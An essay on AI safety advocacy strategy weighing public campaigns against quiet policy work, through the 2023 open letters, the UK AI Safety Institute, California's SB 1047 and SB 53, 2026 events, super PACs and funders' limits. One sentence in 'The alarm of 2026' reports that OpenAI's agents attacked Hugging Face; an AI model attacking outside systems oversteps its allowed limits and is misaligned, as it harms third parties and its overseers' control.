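An interview that doesn't help research may still persuade a legislator. Politicians notice what voters and journalists care about, and one law can bind every large developer in a country. But publicity also alerts companies that oppose such a law. People in AI safety have argued since at least 2023 about whether to seek a mass audience or work quietly with officials.

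### The case for public pressure

In *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public* (2023), Holly Elmore, who went on to lead PauseAI US, argued for taking AI safety to a mass audience. At the time, much of the field's policy effort went into influencing companies and officials in private. Elmore thought ordinary people could understand the danger well enough to demand action, and that their demands would make strong proposals politically possible. PauseAI wants an international treaty to stop the training of the most powerful AI systems until people know how to build them safely. AI companies have obvious reasons to resist such a treaty, so its supporters think they need voters to back it.

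The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, it named policymakers and their staff as its main audience. It also wanted to reach the public, partly because elected officials care what the public thinks, but it wasn't investing in protests. By September 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, it was planning a march on Washington that would go ahead if 100,000 people signed up.

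MIRI's public work has persuaded at least one legislator. thezvi reports that the book Nate Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky convinced Representative Greg Casar that AI threatens humanity's survival, before the events of summer 2026 made meetings with legislators easy to get. One member of Congress can introduce a bill or question a witness, so a book can affect policy without changing national opinion.

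Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field may never get what it wants without a broader base of support. Building that base is slow, and *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) argues that the groups trying to do it are badly short of money. These groups also have trouble working together. PauseAI's global and American organisations split acrimoniously in 2026, so US volunteers now have to choose between them.

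### The case for working quietly

In *The Flood*, Leicht worries that when newly rich employees of AI companies start spending on politics, their money could provoke opponents and make AI safety look like one faction's project if it visibly goes to a few like-minded groups. Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations, and he thinks they share a narrow view of tactics and have every incentive to protect their position. He expects some donors to give these groups more than they can use well, and others to give nothing.

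Leicht wants donors to stay involved in politics and to support a wider range of organisations and candidates in both parties before the 2028 presidential election, so that neither party's primary turns into a contest of slogans about AI.

Publicity may also lead to bad laws. Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would hold back alignment research, which needs capable models to study, and could move development to less careful countries. If she is right, a campaign for a pause would do more damage by succeeding than by failing.

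The two sides disagree mainly about what prevents good laws. Public pressure should help if officials already know what to do but fear the companies, but it may produce a hasty law or a symbolic gesture if they don't know what to do. Publicity can also lead a whole industry to organise against a bill that nobody had opposed. Past cases help show how often each of these happens.

### From the 2023 letters to a government institute

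In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. No leading company announced a pause. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, had set up his own AI company that March.

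In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement made no policy demand, so people who disagreed about a pause could all sign it, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did.

The British government changed direction over the same months.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
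|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | The pause letter appears |
| 29 March | A UK policy paper proposes no new AI law |
| 24 April | The UK announces a £100 million taskforce on large AI models |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The extinction statement appears |
| 7 June | The UK announces an international summit on AI safety |
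| 1–2 November | The summit meets, and the taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |

The extinction statement can't have caused the taskforce, which came five weeks earlier, or the meeting with the three companies, where existential threats were already on the agenda. It may have affected the summit. Sunak publicly responded to the statement that the government was looking very carefully at the issue, and he announced the summit about a week later. But governments don't usually plan a summit in a week, and Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in AI. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have drawn ministers' attention without any letter.

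Publicity probably made it easier to announce a safety summit and to get people to attend. The taskforce mattered at least as much, because it meant the government had money and a team in place before the summit began. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, had published an essay in April about slowing the race to build very powerful AI. When ministers wanted a lasting result to announce in November, they could turn the team into an institute.

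The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tests models and publishes research. Neither the summit nor the institute produced binding rules for AI developers in Britain. People who wanted a pause would call this outcome a failure, but those who wanted governments to employ people who understand AI would count it among the field's best results.

The White House also acted in 2023, securing voluntary safety commitments from seven companies in July. In October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report the training of very large models. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An executive order can follow a burst of attention within months, but the next president can revoke it immediately.

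### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline for a California law in September 2023 and introduced the full bill, SB 1047, the following February. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and, later, hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety's political arm was one of the bill's official sponsors, so people who knew the subject helped Wiener with the text.

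The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, before most people had heard of it. Opposition grew over the summer. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors objected, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Wiener weakened the bill in August, and Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Supporters included Musk, more than 100 actors and other entertainers, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies.

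Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message he objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, even when they were used for low-risk tasks, while smaller models might prove just as dangerous. Company lobbying is an obvious alternative explanation, but nobody outside his office can say how much it influenced him. He signed 17 other AI bills that month, so he wasn't opposed to AI laws in general.

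The campaign had a drafted bill, a determined sponsor, expert help and famous supporters, but it still lost. Public attention didn't protect the bill from well-funded opponents and one official with a veto.

The same day, Newsom announced that he would ask a group of academic experts for advice. They published their final report in June 2025, and Wiener used it to expand a new bill, SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

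SB 53 is much narrower. Large developers have to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. They don't have to hire auditors or be able to shut a model down. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The strictest duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million, for which one fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

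Both sides of the advocacy debate can cite this case in their favor. Celebrities paid less attention to SB 53 than to SB 1047, and it passed after experts had worked out a proposal that a leading company could accept. But Newsom formed the expert group because he had vetoed SB 1047, and he would have had less reason to look for an alternative if fewer people had cared about that bill. The companies also had a reason to compromise, since they had seen a stricter bill pass both chambers.

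Publicity probably made AI safety an issue Newsom had to deal with, and quieter work probably determined what he signed. A donor who paid only for the 2024 campaign would have stopped too soon, because Wiener and his allies were still working on the issue in 2025 and had a new draft.

### The alarm of 2026

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, the pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters had increased as much in one week as in the whole previous year. AI still ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime, according to thezvi.

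Employees of AI companies made a public appeal in the letter "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed to the first proposal. According to Astral Codex Ten, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei that AI development needed pacing.

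Seventeen days later, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. By mid-October a new government body, the Super Intelligence Force, had met for the first time. It ordered a report on AI risks and assigned one official to set up a way to report incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

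This sequence is consistent with public pressure working quickly, but at least three other things favored the same outcome. The Hugging Face attack had given officials and executives a reason to worry even if no voter had heard of it. Companies may prefer a voluntary accord to a law, and signing one could help them argue that a law is unnecessary. Employees also have influence that the public lacks, because a company can't easily replace its best researchers, so the letter could have moved executives without any newspaper coverage.

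Some employees doubted that the promises would last. One group formed a coalition of concerned staff across the major companies to hold chief executives to their promises, and another organiser tried to start a labour union focused on safety. If these groups survive, they could keep up the pressure after reporters lose interest. A useful test of the accord will be whether any company publishes an auditor's criticism of its safety work.

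Binding rules came from the states. In 2026 Illinois passed a law on auditing AI developers, taking up an idea that Newsom had rejected as part of SB 1047. Its legislators could learn from California's two attempts, so the law can't be credited entirely to national alarm. States can also seek binding results without new AI laws. In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under existing consumer-protection law, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. Their lawyers knew how to apply that law and reused an approach from a case against Meta.

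In Congress, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, presented a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. Leicht describes it as a national version of the most ambitious state laws, with stronger enforcement and more money for the federal centre that tests AI models. In exchange, it would override many state AI laws, as the industry has long wanted. Campaigners who demand "federal action" without saying what kind could end up helping to replace state rules with weaker ones.

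### Industry money and the November elections

Much of the organised opposition to AI regulation went through Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates). It launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law. Other legislators could see that they might be targeted too if they sponsored such a law.

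People who prefer quiet work had feared this backlash, which began well before the alarm of 2026. The state bills seem to have been enough to provoke it. To prevent the opposition, advocates would have had to avoid proposing laws as well as avoiding publicity.

Safety groups responded with committees of their own. Public First Action supports a nonpartisan super PAC, a Democratic one called Jobs and Democracy and a Republican one called Defending Our Values. Anthropic gave the group $40 million in 2026 but barred it from using at least $20 million of that to influence federal elections. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* that at least $5.5 million of what Public First Action had passed to super PACs came from other donors, whose names it hadn't disclosed. Withholding the names is legal, and a donor who openly gave $500,000 called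 it "pretty standard". But the group campaigns for AI companies to be more transparent, so opponents can easily criticize its secrecy.

By October, Hashim and Irwin judged that Leading the Future was in serious trouble and that safety committees had become a major force. Leading the Future had reported no new donations for the previous quarter, but this is weaker evidence of trouble than it sounds, because a committee that starts with $100 million may not need to raise more. A related committee that supports data centres also reported no donations, yet it soon spent $400,000 on a candidate in South Carolina.

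After the vote, the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for AI regulation, concluded that the results favoured candidates who backed regulation. A win rate alone can't show that AI made the difference, because a committee that backs only safe incumbents can report an excellent record without changing anything. Suppose a committee backs 20 candidates and 16 win. If forecasters had expected 15 to win anyway, the committee can claim at most one extra seat, and even that could be luck.

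Spending can also influence candidates without changing who wins. Leicht reports that heavy spending by industry had already led some candidates to stop commenting on AI. A donor could measure this by counting how many candidates in competitive races took a position on AI before and after the first adverts appeared. If spending by both sides made candidates avoid the subject, safety groups could win most of their races and still find fewer members of Congress willing to sponsor a bill.

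### Have the parties divided?

Voters haven't divided much by party over AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it. A few years earlier, Republicans had been more worried than Democrats. In September 2026, Shor still found that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action, even after he reminded respondents of the risk from China.

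Legislative votes also crossed party lines. The 32 California senators who first passed SB 1047 included Republicans. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, after objections from Republican governors, state attorneys general of both parties and child-safety groups. Few of these objectors were mainly worried about extinction, which suggests that a broad coalition can protect states' ability to pass safety laws without agreeing on the reason.

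National leaders show clearer signs of division. Trump cancelled Biden's order, and in December 2025 he signed another directing the federal government to challenge state AI laws. More Democrats than Republicans in Congress rushed to learn about AI in September 2026, and thezvi expected voters' growing attention to AI to hurt Republicans. If Democrats decide that the issue wins them elections, they may campaign on it, and Republicans may then defend AI companies more firmly. The White House accord is evidence against this division, since a Republican president signed it.

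Donors have found it hard to balance the field politically. lukeprog of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that his team had looked for right-of-centre policy groups for years but lacked promising ones to fund, and he invited people to start some. Money alone can't fix this shortage quickly, because a conservative legislator is more likely to trust advisers with a long record in conservative politics.

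A campaign that wants to avoid partisan division can look at who speaks for it and who sponsors its bills. If every sponsor for two years comes from one party, the campaign has a problem, even if polls still show support in both parties.

### What funders refuse to support

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's limits on advocacy reflect the same worries about backlash. Jaan Tallinn, its first funder, wants some very restrictive policies, including speed limits for AI development, liability laws and off-switches. But according to Manifund, Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the fund's rounds, doesn't want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI, or to work with people who spread messages advocating violence. So a group that shares Tallinn's aims can still be refused because of how it campaigns.

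Someone attacked Sam Altman's home in April 2026, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Even a funder who doesn't believe that peaceful protest leads to violence might worry about supporting a group that can't control its followers.

"Inflame" is much harder to define than "advocate violence". An accurate advert about a company's broken promise may make people angry, and their anger may be what gets a law passed. Survival and Flourishing Corp's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that SFC can object to any grant whose risks it thinks outweigh the benefits. Only four of the nine organisations that advise it on disputed cases have agreed to be named. All nine had earlier received its recommendations or worked with it, and it especially values advice from groups active in the same area as the applicant. These groups know the work best, but they may also compete with the applicant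 for money or disagree with its tactics. Applicants can't check for this if they don't know who gave the advice.

The company also expects to decline more AI grants if there is more "AI-related chaos". That makes sense if mistakes do more harm in a crisis. But legislators are most willing to listen during a crisis, so advocacy groups could find this money hardest to get when it would be most useful. They would need to raise it earlier, or from other donors. The Future of Life Institute is one possibility, since its programme for video creators favours content about companies racing to replace people and losing control of AI.

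Some of the fund's own recommenders objected to how it applied its limits. One wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the fund had tried out confusing eligibility rules in 2026, some of which were meant to avoid funding a large share of "advocacy" projects. The recommender thought these rules wasted evaluators' time, left applicants uncertain and risked missing good grants. A second recommender endorsed the whole post and added that the fund had asked him to wait for a final policy in September before writing about his main concern.

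These complaints are more about unclear and late rules than about limits themselves. Before applications open, a funder could address most of them by publishing examples of campaigns it would and wouldn't support. An advocacy group that is refused early can seek other funding, but one that waits five months for an answer may miss the legislative session it was preparing for.

### When attention turns into law

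The decisions that followed a burst of attention most quickly didn't bind any company.

| Decision | Counted from | Time taken | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK summit announced | Pause letter | 11 weeks | No |
| SB 1047 vetoed | Introduction of the bill | Almost 8 months | Would have been |
| SB 53 signed | Introduction of the bill | Almost 9 months | Yes |
| White House accord signed | Amodei's essay | 17 days | No |

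A president or prime minister can announce a summit or an accord within weeks, while a law has to go through committees, amendments and votes. The two California bills took eight or nine months even after a first draft existed. If public interest stays high for only six weeks, a group that starts drafting at the peak will present its bill to legislators who have moved on.

Attention therefore seems most likely to produce a law when a draft proposal already exists. The draft needs to be specific enough for a legislature's lawyers to work with, and a shorter version is useful in case the full one fails. Advocates often complain that governance researchers publish good ideas that nobody turns into legal text. Paying someone to write that text costs much less than a national advertising campaign.

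A proposal also needs a sponsor who will keep pursuing it after a defeat. Wiener spent two years on California's laws, and SB 53 would probably not have passed in 2025 if he had given up after the veto. Sponsors take political risks, particularly when a committee with $100 million is looking for politicians to target, so a campaign can help by showing a sponsor that local voters approve.

Staff have to be available when attention peaks. At Nate Soares's crowded meeting in Washington, a policy specialist with a draft bill could have given the legislators something to introduce. Hiring and training such a person during the crisis would take too long. If each specialist cost $200,000 a year (an invented figure), a group could keep three through two quiet years for $1.2 million.

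Even all of this failed in 2024, because Newsom could veto the bill and had reasons to. Before paying for publicity, a donor should ask who could still block the proposal and whether more attention would change that person's mind. If the obstacle is a committee chair who has never heard of the bill, hearing from a few constituents may be enough. A governor who is hearing from both sides may be swayed more by an independent report or one company's endorsement than by another million viewers.
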